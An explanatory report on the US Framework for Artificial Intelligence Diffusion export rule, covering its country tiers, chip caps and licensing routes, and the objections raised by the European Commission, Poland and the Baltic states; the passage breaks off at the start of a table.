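# European Union and member-state objections to the US AI Diffusion rule

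## How the rule divided the EU, and Washington's reasons

The AI Diffusion rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was a US export regulation that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued it in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Ten European Union members could keep buying the chips almost freely, while the other seventeen faced a quota. The European Commission, Poland, the Baltic states and others objected to the unequal treatment of allies and to the rule's effect on the EU's single market, in which goods, services, capital and people move between member states without internal barriers. BIS never enforced the limits. In May 2025 it told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and said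 it would publish a formal notice rescinding it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

An advanced AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) such as Nvidia's H100, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training means feeding a model large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the output is good. For the most advanced models, this takes thousands of chips and several months or more, according to the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Chips are easier to control than weights because anyone who steals a finished set of weights can copy it in moments, while a hall full of processors is much harder to move unnoticed.

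US export controls can apply to AI chips made outside the United States. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports of items under US jurisdiction. These include a foreign-made chip if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it was made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Before January 2025, this test applied mainly to AI chips bound for certain groups of countries. BIS then extended it to chips bound for any country, so an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and shipped straight to Warsaw would need US authorization.

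### One licence requirement, three tiers

The starting point was the same for everybody: to export an advanced AI chip anywhere in the world, a seller needed a licence. BIS then took much of this back through exceptions, and how much it took back depended on the country. (Chips that nobody designed or sold for data centres, such as gaming cards, stayed exempt outside the embargoed countries.)

Tier 1 is the common name for the 18 allies and partners that faced almost no limits. Eight are outside the EU: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Tier 3, which in effect could not buy the chips, covers Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. No EU member is on the Tier 3 list in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie. Tier 2 covers all other countries,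 about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

BIS listed countries one by one and had no entry for the EU as a whole. The result was this:

- **Tier 1, ten members:** Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.
- **Tier 2, seventeen members:** Poland, Czechia, Slovakia and Hungary; the Baltic states of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania; Romania, Bulgaria, Slovenia and Croatia; Austria and Luxembourg; and Portugal, Greece, Malta and Cyprus.

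Some accounts put Luxembourg in the first group. It is not on the list.

A buyer in Tier 1 needed no licence but had to sign a one-time certificate. The buyer promised not to pass the chips to any company located or headquartered outside Tier 1 without BIS's authorisation, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. A German firm could therefore buy any number of H100s but needed American permission to send some to a customer in Poland.

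### The country cap

For Tier 2, BIS would presume approval of licence applications until the country reached its cap, and would refuse applications after that. The cap was 790,000,000 units of "total processing performance", or TPP. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H100 manages about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

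989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

Most accounts of the rule give the cap as about 50,000 chips, but that figure holds only for the H100. The American AI developer Anthropic, in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), puts Nvidia's newer GB200 at 2,500 trillion operations per second, or 40,000 TPP. At that rating, the same cap would allow fewer than 20,000 chips, with the same total computing power.

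The 50,000-chip cap covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole. Under the operative text, licensed chips counted "cumulatively beginning in 2025". Press reports disagreed on whether the figure was yearly, possibly because one sentence in BIS's introduction refers to totals "in a given calendar year". Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke, went missing or left the country were subtracted from the total.

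Every Tier 2 country had the same cap regardless of size, so Malta could import as much as Poland or India. A government could raise its cap to as much as 1.58 billion TPP, double the standard amount, by giving Washington assurances about how it would protect the chips. When BIS published the rule, the list of countries that had done so was empty.

### Getting chips outside the cap

Despite its name, the "country cap" limited only ordinary licensed purchases in practice, not the total number of chips a country could have. Countries could also obtain chips in three other ways.

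The simplest option was to buy few chips. A single buyer could import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These chips did not count against the cap either, according to the shipping company TecEx's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*. The buyer had to purchase directly, not through a distributor, and BIS counted a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, so a large group could not claim the allowance for each subsidiary. An allowance of 1,700 chips is a lot for a university or a mid-sized company, but not for someone building a large data centre.

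Larger data-centre operators could apply to BIS for advance approval as validated end users. BIS offered two versions of this status, and the difference matters a good deal for the EU.

*National* validated end users could have their headquarters anywhere outside Tier 3, so this was the route open to a Polish or Lithuanian company. Each approval covered one country, and the ceiling for each company in that country rose every quarter, from 633,000,000 TPP at the start of 2025 to 5,064,000,000 in 2027. At 15,824 TPP per H100, those ceilings equal almost exactly 40,000 and 320,000 chips, which suggests that BIS planned in terms of H100s. The 320,000 figure was the 2027 limit for one approved company, and a country could have several such companies. Some reports mistakenly gave it as Lithuania's national limit.

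*Universal* status was open only to companies headquartered in Tier 1, which included the United States, so a Dutch cloud provider could apply but a Czech one could not. One approval let a company build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3. The company could place at most 25% of its total computing power outside Tier 1, and at most 7% in any single country outside Tier 1. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

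The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that chips going to validated end users of either kind did not count toward the country's total.

| Limit | TPP | In H100s | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | Each calendar year |
| Country cap | 790,000,000 | 49,900 | 2025–2027 in total |
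| Country cap, doubled | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 | 2025–2027 in total |
| National validated end user, per company and country | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | Installed by the first quarter of 2025 |
| The same | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | Installed by 2027 |

To be approved, applicants would have had to meet the US government's "FedRAMP High" security standard, vet staff, report their chips twice a year and remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. National applicants would also have had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers. It is somewhat unclear what their governments would have had to do. One passage says that Washington "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving a company, but the guidelines attached to the rule make an arrangement between the two governments a condition of approval.

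The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more capable than the best openly available one. Even a validated end user needed further authorisation to train such a model at a site in Tier 2. A data centre in Lithuania might eventually hold 320,000 H100s, but its operator would still need that authorisation to train a frontier model there.

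### Where the company came from

The rule considered both location and where the buyer and its ultimate parent company had their headquarters. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of Volvo, the Swedish carmaker majority-owned by China's Geely. Sweden was in Tier 1, but by SemiAnalysis' reading Volvo would count as Chinese.

Inside the EU, the test depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where the chips were going. A Polish company with a data centre in Frankfurt, for example, would not qualify for the Tier 1 exception and would need a licence, because Germany was in Tier 1 but Poland was in Tier 2. It is unclear how the licence application would be judged, because one paragraph of the rule sets a presumption of approval for chips going to Germany and the next puts companies headquartered in Poland under the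 quota policy.

In the reverse case, a German company building in Poland also needs a licence, because the chips are going to a Tier 2 country. But the law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *The Parting Blow*, reads the rule as giving a presumption of approval to any recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Tier 1. The German company would therefore probably get its chips. Under the counting method the Bureau of Industry and Security described, they would use up part of Poland's cap unless the company had validated status.

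### Washington's reasons

The best argument for a worldwide system is that a determined buyer can evade narrower controls by setting up in a country they don't cover. BIS had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and extended the restrictions to more countries a year later. Citing press reports it considered credible, it said Chinese companies had still bought the chips through foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. If every country were subject to a licence requirement, BIS would at least know who was buying, where, and how much.

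The quota had two further purposes: to limit how much could be diverted through any one country, and to pressure companies to become validated end users. BIS wrote that the allocations would "encourage" companies to qualify for that status, which required them to accept security conditions and inspections. On this view, the cap was the default for unvetted operators, and large volumes were for those willing to let Washington vet them.

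Washington's second reason was the risk posed by the most advanced AI models. US agencies expected the next generation of models to make it easier for non-experts to develop chemical or biological weapons, and to support powerful cyberattacks. A terrorist group that stole such a model's weights might keep that capability permanently. BIS therefore wanted the largest clusters, and the models trained on them, in places with a comparatively low risk of theft or misuse. It set the ceilings for national validated end users so that their clusters would stay about twelve months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models required. The delay would give developers and governments time to understand each generation and build safeguards before the means to train such models became widespread.

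BIS also maintained that the rule would barely affect most buyers. Small orders were exempt, openly published models were not controlled, and anyone could still use American models over the internet. A company in Riga could lose the ability to build a very large cluster but still use models trained on one.

BIS gave two criteria for placing a country in Tier 1. The government had to have measures in place to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI for the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. The first criterion can be checked, but the second is much vaguer, and BIS refers to economic benefits instead when it repeats it in the part of the rule on model weights. BIS published no country-by-country assessment with the list, so it is unclear whether the criteria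 explain why Spain was in Tier 1 and Portugal was not.

Some of the American AI industry agreed with the approach, including Anthropic, which told BIS on 29 April 2025 that it "strongly supports" the rule and wanted it tightened. It warned that a delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. Its main argument was that computing power decides who leads in AI. It cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI finding that since late 2021 American laboratories had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese ones about threefold. It also quoted the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who named the chip embargo as the company's main constraint. Anthropic expected the benefit of the controls to grow, because by 2027 training costs could be perhaps ten times higher for countries limited to older, uncontrolled chips.

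This is decent evidence that keeping chips from China works. It is weaker evidence for a quota on Portugal, which depends on how many chips would have leaked through Portugal, and the Epoch AI figures don't measure that. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in keeping AI infrastructure in American hands, an aim it states openly in its comment. Chipmakers had the opposite interest. Their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, or SIA (2025), called the rule "poorly calibrated" and rejected the claim that it affected only the frontier, saying that it also covered mainstream computing products.

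### The calendar

BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2025, and it took legal effect that day. Because it was an interim final rule, which applies while the agency is still collecting comments, companies and foreign governments had no formal chance to comment beforehand. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published the rule on 15 January.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with the rule, and public comments were due the same day. Licensed exports counted against the country caps from 13 January 2025, while the strictest security conditions for data centres were set to apply from 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's docket (2025) held 67 comments when the comment period closed.

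## What the Commission, Poland, the Baltic states and others objected to

The European Commission, the EU's executive, responded on the day BIS announced the rule with a statement of three short paragraphs by Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible for technology policy, and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner for trade and economic security. Ministers in Poland, Estonia and Lithuania spoke out over the next three days. They and the Commission all disliked the list of Tier 1 countries, but for different reasons, and they did not all want Washington to respond in the same way.

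### The Commission's statement of 13 January

*Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* expressed concern about limits on "selected EU Member States and their companies". The mention of companies matters because the rule's limits also depended on where a buyer was headquartered.

Their main argument was that unlimited European purchases would benefit the US economy and US security, because the two sides already cooperate closely and the EU is "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

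The Commission's economic argument is easy to accept, since American companies earn revenue from every server sold in Vilnius and the American chip industry's trade body also opposed the rule. Its security argument is weaker, because BIS was worried about diversion and theft, which can happen in a friendly country, and had not called the EU itself a security risk. To answer that concern, the Commission would have needed to show, for example with figures on seizures or prosecutions, that the seventeen Tier 2 members were good at stopping diversion. Virkkunen and Šefčovič did not try to show this in their statement, and could hardly have done so on the first day.

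They also didn't mention the single market, which became the main EU-level objection within days, and they didn't ask Washington to put every member state in Tier 1. They came closest when they described "the EU" as one buyer. Perhaps they thought an argument about American interests would be more persuasive in Washington than one about Europe's internal arrangements. They wrote that they had already raised their concerns with the outgoing administration and looked forward to engaging with the next one. De La Feld (2025), in *New clampdown on chip exports from the US*, took this as a message to Donald Trump, who would take office a week later.

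### The single-market argument

By 15 January the Commission was also criticising the United States for not acting in a "unified manner" with the EU, according to Expats.cz's *Bloomberg* (2025), a report from the Czech news agency ČTK. The next day Virkkunen raised the EU's objections with Dariusz Standerski, a Polish deputy minister for digital affairs. Standerski (2025) described their conversation in a letter to the speaker of the Sejm, the lower house of the Polish parliament. He wrote that Virkkunen had said that discriminating between member states was incompatible with single market principles, and that the EU expected Washington to treat all of them as Tier 1. She had also telephoned Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, to express deep concern, and said that the limits would hurt efforts to build safe and trustworthy AI in Europe.

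This is a second-hand account, written seven weeks later by a minister whose country stood to gain from the argument. But it fits what ČTK had reported, and other Europeans soon made the same case in public.

A German company that buys H100s might want to sell some of them in Austria. Euronews (2025) used these two countries as its example, noted that there are no customs checks between them, and asked whether the Austrian importer would now need a licence. Under the German buyer's Tier 1 certificate, permission would have to come from the US government. Without border checks, the German company would have to enforce the division between tiers itself, even though the EU's single market exists to remove such divisions.

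The rule could also distort investment. A company choosing between Dresden and Wrocław for a large data centre would have a reason to pick Dresden unrelated to land, electricity or staff. Polish officials raised this worry with the US embassy on 14 January, according to Standerski.

Virkkunen had quite a good political argument, because Washington was requiring European companies to treat customers in neighbouring member states as foreigners. But the EU's treaties bind its members and not the United States, so Washington broke no single-market law by sorting the members into two groups. The market in sensitive technology was also not fully unified before 2025. Euronews noted that some member states have their own export controls, which the EU does not always mirror.

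On 11 February 2025, Borys Budka, a Polish member of the European Parliament from the centre-right European People's Party, put an oral question to the Commission on behalf of the committee on industry, research and energy. According to a machine translation of the speech on a website of the German party Partei des Fortschritts, Budka called the restrictions a serious challenge to the single market and said that sorting member states into categories undermined the EU's common commercial policy. Under that policy, member states leave trade negotiations to the EU and expect other countries to deal with them as a bloc.

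The subject was sensitive because the US, having split the EU over chips, might try to split it over tariffs as well. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs to hold wide-ranging debates on transatlantic relations* (2025), trade was at the top of the agenda for most political groups that week, with Trump threatening tariffs on European products.

Most of Budka's questions, though, were about what Europe should do for itself. Budka asked how the restrictions would affect the EU's AI factories, which are supercomputing centres for training and developing models, and how the Commission would reduce the harm to the capped countries. Budka also asked whether the Commission would speed up AI chip production in the EU and update the Chips Act, the EU's programme for expanding its semiconductor industry. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) had reported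 in January that EU authorities and AI specialists also feared the controls could derail plans to train models on European supercomputers.

Europe was unlikely to be able to make the chips itself any time soon. According to De La Feld, the Chips Act aims to double the EU's share of the world semiconductor market to 20% by 2030, a target that covers chips of every kind. Poland Insight's *Europe announces massive investments in artificial intelligence* reported that Michał Kobosko, another Polish member of the Parliament, saw "no basis" for the American restrictions but accepted that Europe could not yet do without American suppliers.

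Parliament had scheduled the debate without a resolution, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), so it did not vote on a common position.

### Poland

The timing was embarrassing for the Polish government. Only the week before, Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, had told parliament that Poland would lead Europe in building AI factories (Notes from Poland, 2025). On 15 January he called the American decision "incomprehensible". He told reporters that Washington had not informed Poland beforehand and did not understand "that it has a loyal ally", according to *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025) by PAP, the national news agency. He also said that the United States should treat all EU countries the same way.

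Poland's case centred on its loyalty to the United States. Three organisations representing the country's computing and telecommunications industry made this case in a letter to the US embassy on 27 January, the Polish Information Technology Society's *A letter from the Polish ICT industry*. They noted that Poland had sent troops to Afghanistan and Iraq, hosts American soldiers and buys large quantities of American weapons. Poland also lies on NATO's eastern flank, where Russia uses hybrid tactics against members of the alliance, so they argued that it should have the most modern technology available for the sake of the whole alliance.

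This is a better answer to BIS than the Commission's general remark about cooperation. One of the two criteria for Tier 1 concerned common security interests, which Poland can clearly claim to share, and Ireland was in Tier 1 without being in NATO. But the other criterion concerned preventing diversion, and the presence of American soldiers does not show whether a distributor in Warsaw checks its customers.

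Poland also complained that nobody had consulted it. Standerski told the Sejm that the digital affairs ministry had no information about any consultation with Poland before the announcement. The complaint was fair, but no foreign government had a formal say beforehand.

The lack of an explanation was more serious. When Polish officials met US embassy staff on 14 January, the Americans could not tell them which factors had kept Poland out of Tier 1, Standerski wrote. Leopoldo Rubinacci, a deputy director-general in the Commission's trade department, told the Parliament's trade committee on 19 February that the United States had "simply not given us an explanation". Several members were annoyed that the Commission did not know more, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission's strategy*.

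The strongest part of the Polish objection is that a government can't correct a fault if nobody will tell it what the fault is. Standerski went further in late January, telling two committees of the European Parliament that the decision was arbitrary and had no substantive basis. That may be right, but the only evidence was that the Americans had not given their reasons, and they may have had some.

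Poland held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments meet, in the first half of 2025. This gave it another reason to object and a better platform than most members had. On 28 January the Polish government's committee for the presidency adopted talking points on the restrictions. The committee argued that treating members differently undermined the digital single market, broke up the EU as a trading bloc and set a dangerous precedent. The presidency also encouraged the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service to seek an end to the restrictions on behalf of all the members.

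These objections did not depend on an immediate shortage of chips. Standerski said on Polish radio that Poland was using less than 10% of its new limit and that the cap would not hold back Polish AI in 2025 or 2026. The three industry organisations also wrote that no current project was affected. They were worried about later years and about what the list implied for Poland's standing in Washington. Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025) reports that Standerski also warned that the decision could damage Polish-American economic relations and affect investment elsewhere in Central and Eastern Europe.

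Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, put the long-term worry more bluntly, writing that Tier 2 countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people), according to Notes from Poland. This exaggerates what BIS wrote, though not wildly, since BIS had planned a one-generation lag.

### Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania

In the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' three-sentence *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, the ministers objected to the exclusion of several countries from "Paragraph (a) to Supplement No.5 to Part 740", the Tier 1 list. They warned that this could undermine their own AI ecosystems and create artificial divisions in the single market, a risk Virkkunen and Šefčovič had not mentioned.

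The word "ecosystems" echoes BIS's second criterion for Tier 1, though the ministers may not have intended the echo. If the Baltic states fell short on that criterion, a cap on their chips would make it harder for them to meet it, although the ministers did not say this explicitly.

Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, brought up NATO first when he responded on 16 January. *Estonian PM says US move to divide Europe in two 'unfortunate'* (Baltic Times, 2025) reports him saying that someone in Washington had divided Europe in two and put "NATO's biggest contributors", Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, on the second list. All four were among the alliance's bigger defence spenders as a share of national income, but France and Germany, both in Tier 1, spent far more than any of them in absolute terms. Michal also pointed to the region's exchange of security information with the United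 States. This was closer to BIS's concerns, since it suggests that Washington already trusted these governments with secrets.

Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, was harsher, calling the decision "completely thoughtless and harmful" (SpaceDaily, *Estonia slams 'harmful' US curbs on AI chip exports*, 2025). In a longer statement in The Baltic Times, he argued that it would harm the United States as well as the countries on the second list, and would directly affect AI projects that Estonia and other EU members had planned or already begun. He said that the EU works as a common market in research too, and that a united Europe could more easily join the Americans against untrustworthy technology. This form of the single-market argument is more useful for an American audience because it gives the US government a reason to care. Tsahkna called the decision an "error" and wanted the US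 to correct it quickly.

Lithuania's economy and innovation minister, Lukas Savickas, called the American position surprising but assumed there might be a good reason for it. He asked where Lithuania had "made mistakes in recent years" and promised to put the question to the US ambassador. He said that if Lithuania could fix something, it had to do so.

LRT's *US excludes Lithuania from AI chip partners, imposes export controls* (2025) reported other theories from Vilnius about why Lithuania was excluded. Juozas Olekas, deputy speaker of the Lithuanian parliament, blamed a former foreign minister's loud anti-Chinese rhetoric, which he thought had earned the country nothing in Washington. Simonas Černiauskas, head of the IT industry association Infobalt, thought the market might simply be too small. LRT, the public broadcaster, itself mentioned that companies in the Baltic states had been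 involved in re-exporting sanctioned goods to Russia. Only this last suggestion matches a criterion BIS had published, but it was still a guess. It is also hard to reconcile with Tsahkna's position that the listing was a mistake, because re-exports to Russia would be a real problem for a country to fix.

### What they wanted instead

Virkkunen asked for every EU member to be placed in Tier 1, which would have stopped the rule from dividing the single market. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's main European trade association, which represents more than 45,000 businesses, asked for the same. On 14 January it had complained about the unequal treatment of EU members and NATO allies, and proposed a joint EU-US council on critical technology and dual-use goods, meaning civilian products that can also serve military purposes (DIGITALEUROPE, 2025).

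In its formal comment to BIS on 9 May, DIGITALEUROPE urged the United States to recognise the EU as a "single, unified entity". It argued that putting all member states in one tier would be simpler for companies and would protect the digital single market, and that member states increasingly share security interests and defence projects as well as a market. It also warned that the caps could keep computing clusters in Tier 2 below the size needed to train the most advanced models. The rule was partly intended to have this effect.

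The association listed Switzerland among the European partners that had lost out, but a single tier for the EU would not have changed Switzerland's status.

The Polish industry organisations asked for much less. They wanted Washington to move Poland into the first category but did not ask the same for any other country. They accepted the ban on sales to China and Russia and did not argue against sorting countries into groups.

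As holder of the EU Council presidency, Poland called for equal treatment of all member states. But at a meeting with a State Department official on 16 January, its representatives also said that the decision should change in Poland's favour, according to Standerski. If Washington had offered to promote Poland alone, the Polish government would have had to choose between the two requests.

It is less clear how far other governments shared these views. Standerski wrote that member states sent their national positions to the Commission on 6 February, at its request, but named only Poland among them. His account doesn't show what Austria or Portugal wanted, or whether any Tier 1 government objected to a division that favoured it.

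In its *Contribution of the Czech Confederation of Industry to the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic, the country's largest employers' association, asked BIS on 26 March to replace the new list with the existing country groups. US export regulations have long sorted countries into lettered groups, which exporters routinely use to check whether a shipment needs a licence. Using these groups would have spared companies from learning another classification.

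The most likely candidate for exemption was Country Group A:5, a list of close partners that qualify for lighter licensing. It covers 25 of the EU's 27 members, including Czechia, Poland and the Baltic states. It also includes India and Turkey, which Washington might not have wanted to exempt. Cyprus and Malta are in a separate group with fewer privileges, so exempting A:5 would probably have satisfied most of the objectors without giving Virkkunen the equal treatment she had asked for.

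## Was the division justified, and would it have done harm?

### What could explain the list?

The seventeen EU members in Tier 2 included all thirteen countries that joined in 2004 or later. The other four were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. Luxembourg was a founding member, Portugal joined on the same day as Spain, and Austria joined on the same day as Finland and Sweden. Spain, Finland and Sweden were all in Tier 1.

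Weak export controls would be a better reason for the division, since preventing diversion was one of the Bureau of Industry and Security's two criteria. The current version of the bureau's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* shows how the US classifies countries by the four main international export control regimes, which cover conventional arms and dual-use goods (the Wassenaar Arrangement), missile technology, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear supplies. Of the seventeen EU states outside Tier 1, eight have exactly the same marks as France and Germany: Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Luxembourg, Poland and Portugal. Seven more, including the Baltic states, lack only the mark for the missile regime. Only Cyprus and Malta look clearly different. Taiwan, which was in Tier 1, belongs to none of the four regimes.

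Membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement doesn't prove that a country enforces export controls well. Russia is on the list of participants in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 743*. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, infers that the US also unofficially screened partners for re-export controls and enforcement that matched its own, and that it doubted some otherwise dependable allies. The paper adds that close partners in Eastern Europe had been flagged as diversion risks, but doesn't say by whom or on what evidence. In CEPA's *Trump Should Support European AI Allies*, Pablo Chavez and Matthew Eitel argued that Poland and the Baltic states had committed themselves to preventing diversion, and that Washington should state any real concerns publicly.

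A little direct evidence comes from Lithuania, where Rėdas Šimelis works for 3RTechnology, the country's largest importer of Nvidia products. *Will Lithuania be affected by US chip export controls?* (Deveikis, 2025) reports that he gets a message about once a week from somebody who wants 100 accelerators at €25,000 each. One such order would be worth €2.5 million, close to the company's entire 2024 turnover of around €3 million. Šimelis is very cautious about these requests because the company has promised Nvidia to check its customers. He did not rule out sanctions evasion as the reason for the American decision.

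This makes the diversion theory plausible for Lithuania, but a suspicious request doesn't show that any chips were shipped, and it isn't evidence about Portugal. A cap of 50,000 chips is also poorly suited to stopping orders of 100. A buyer could have placed such an order directly with a foreign seller under the small-order exemption. The seller would have had to notify BIS beforehand only if the shipment reached 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s. For smaller shipments, it could have submitted the buyer's certificate up to 30 days afterwards.

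Ties to Russia explain the division even less well. Liang and Chen's *EU urges Trump to reverse Biden's AI export ban* reports speculation that some countries were placed in Tier 2 because their leaders were pro-Russian, or because they were close enough to unfriendly countries to serve as intermediaries. The first explanation might fit Hungary under Viktor Orbán, but hardly Poland or Estonia. Proximity doesn't fit well either, since Finland, which has the EU's longest border with Russia, was in Tier 1, while Portugal, which borders only Spain, was in Tier 2.

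Low demand for AI is another possible explanation for the division. Davies's *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have* reports that Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, found the selection "baffling" but suggested that Washington might have passed over members with less advanced AI development. Hmaidi thought this short-sighted, because Portugal might want big data centres in five years even if it isn't buying them now. The explanation fits Malta but not Greece or Luxembourg, which were about to host two of the EU's first AI factories. Low demand would also be an odd reason for a quota, since a country that buys few chips hardly needs a limit.

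Justinas Mickus, an analyst at a Lithuanian government research centre, came closer. Mickus thought the US was consolidating its existing technology partnerships with East Asia and with a Western Europe centred on Germany. That would account for Taiwan, and perhaps for leaving out Portugal and Greece, but Austria and Luxembourg still look out of place. (Jaan Raik, a computer scientist at Tallinn University of Technology, suspected an attempt to hold back European AI as a whole. In that case it is strange that Washington exempted France, Germany and the Netherlands.)

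Washington had given neither Poland nor the Commission a reason, although the Commission had asked for one, as Agence Europe reported, so everybody was guessing. One Polish MP, Krzysztof Szczucki, asked whether the cause was Poland's failure to pass a cybersecurity law that would exclude high-risk suppliers. This is a reasonable guess, given that BIS wanted validated data centres to remove Chinese networking equipment. Standerski replied by listing Poland's cybersecurity spending and its cooperation with American agencies, but did not say whether the Americans had ever raised the law.

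BIS could settle the matter by publishing its country assessments or, failing that, its record of seizures, investigations and failed inspections for each country. If Portugal's record were much worse than Spain's, treating the two differently would start to make sense. BIS may have had reasons for the list, but it did not justify the list, because it published no such evidence.

### Would the cap have limited anyone?

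In the short term, probably not. Poland had about 5,000 advanced GPUs in January 2025, mostly in universities and research centres, according to PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs. These would not even have counted towards the cap, because they arrived before 2025. Standerski's estimate that Poland would use less than 10% of the limit that year allowed for a plan to double the country's computing capacity with public money, as reported in CIJ News' *US chip import limit challenges Poland’s long-term tech planning* (2025). The two figures fit together, since doubling would mean adding roughly 5,000 chips. Suppose Poland then doubled its stock again in each of the next two years:

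5,000 + 10,000 + 20,000 = 35,000 chips

If all the chips were H100s, 35,000 of them would have used about 70% of the cap. The cap allowed fewer of the newer chips, about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s by CSIS's conversion, so 35,000 GB300s would have been more than twice the limit. The cap also did not rise with the computing power needed for a leading model, which keeps growing.

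The smaller countries were less likely to reach the cap. Tanel Tammet, a professor at Tallinn University of Technology, said it was "completely unrealistic" for Estonia to reach it, according to ERR News' *TalTech professor*. Tammet thought Estonia could easily import around 30,000 chips, but at about €30,000 each they would cost €900 million. In Lithuania, Šimelis expected no effect on 3RTechnology or the national market because the restrictions would start at about €90 million of imports. That figure looks far too low as an estimate of the cap, since 50,000 chips would cost €1.25 billion at Šimelis' own price. A higher cap would make an effect on Lithuania even less likely.

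Raik agreed that Estonia was unlikely to reach its quota soon, but predicted in ERR News' *Computer scientists* that AI investors would hesitate to put money into a restricted country. Raik also said that the quota itself could become critical for Poland. Jaak Vilo of the University of Tartu agreed with Raik that nobody would build an AI data centre in Estonia while it was on the second list.

This argument is stronger than the one about a shortage of chips, because investors care about what they will be able to buy in five years, but it is much harder to test. Estonia had no AI data centres even before the rule, and Vilo pointed out that Finland already attracted them with cheap hydroelectric power and cold air. If an investor had chosen Finland in 2026, it would have been difficult to tell how much the rule had influenced the decision.

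Standerski worried more specifically that uncertainty about American policy would complicate public procurement over several years. The rule's terms support this concern. A licence application had to include a purchase order or an equally firm contract, and the licence would normally last one year. A ministry planning a supercomputer for 2027 would have had to choose a supplier and sign a contract before knowing whether BIS would approve the sale, though it could make the contract conditional on approval. BIS had also set no allocations for the years after 2027.

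The division mattered most to the EU for its possible effect on supercomputers. Five of the nine machines that the EU's joint supercomputing programme had commissioned were in Tier 2 countries: Luxembourg, Czechia, Bulgaria, Slovenia and Portugal. Three more were planned in Greece, Poland and Hungary, according to Science|Business. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said only that the rule "may potentially" affect them. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European network of AI laboratories, argued that even machines with their chips already secured were at risk, because an AI factory would be out of date within three years and need upgrades. But a public supercomputer would have to be very large to use up a national cap by itself, so the more likely problem was delay or competition with private buyers for the same quota.

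The case for long-term harm is strongest for frontier models. PISM judged that 50,000 chips would probably be enough to train an effective generative model now, but not enough in the long run for private companies in Tier 2 to create leading models. Those countries might then have to import the most advanced models. PISM also expected the limits on universal validated end users to hinder large companies from building in Poland. This seems overstated for the very largest companies. Microsoft reportedly bought 485,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation in 2024, and 7% of that single year's purchases is about 34,000, nearly seven times the number in all of Poland. The 25% ceiling might have been tighter, because Poland would have had to compete for a share of it with Malaysia, India and every other Tier 2 country.

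The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that parts of the rule looked more dramatic than they were, since most of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States. Against this kind of argument, CSIS said that telling a country it was never going to win is different from forbidding it to try. That difference probably explains why Polish ministers were so angry about a limit they did not expect to reach, but it is not evidence of economic loss.

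BIS never enforced the cap, so nobody can measure what effect the cap would have had. The next best evidence would be contracts that buyers cancelled or moved between January and May 2025 because of the rule, but Raik and Vilo named none.

### Would the rule have split the single market?

The rule's text is fairly clear on this point. The table shows how the Bureau of Industry and Security would have treated four transactions inside the EU, assuming the orders were too large for the small-order exemption and the companies lacked validated status.

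| Transaction | Licence needed? | Likely treatment of an application |
|---|---|---|
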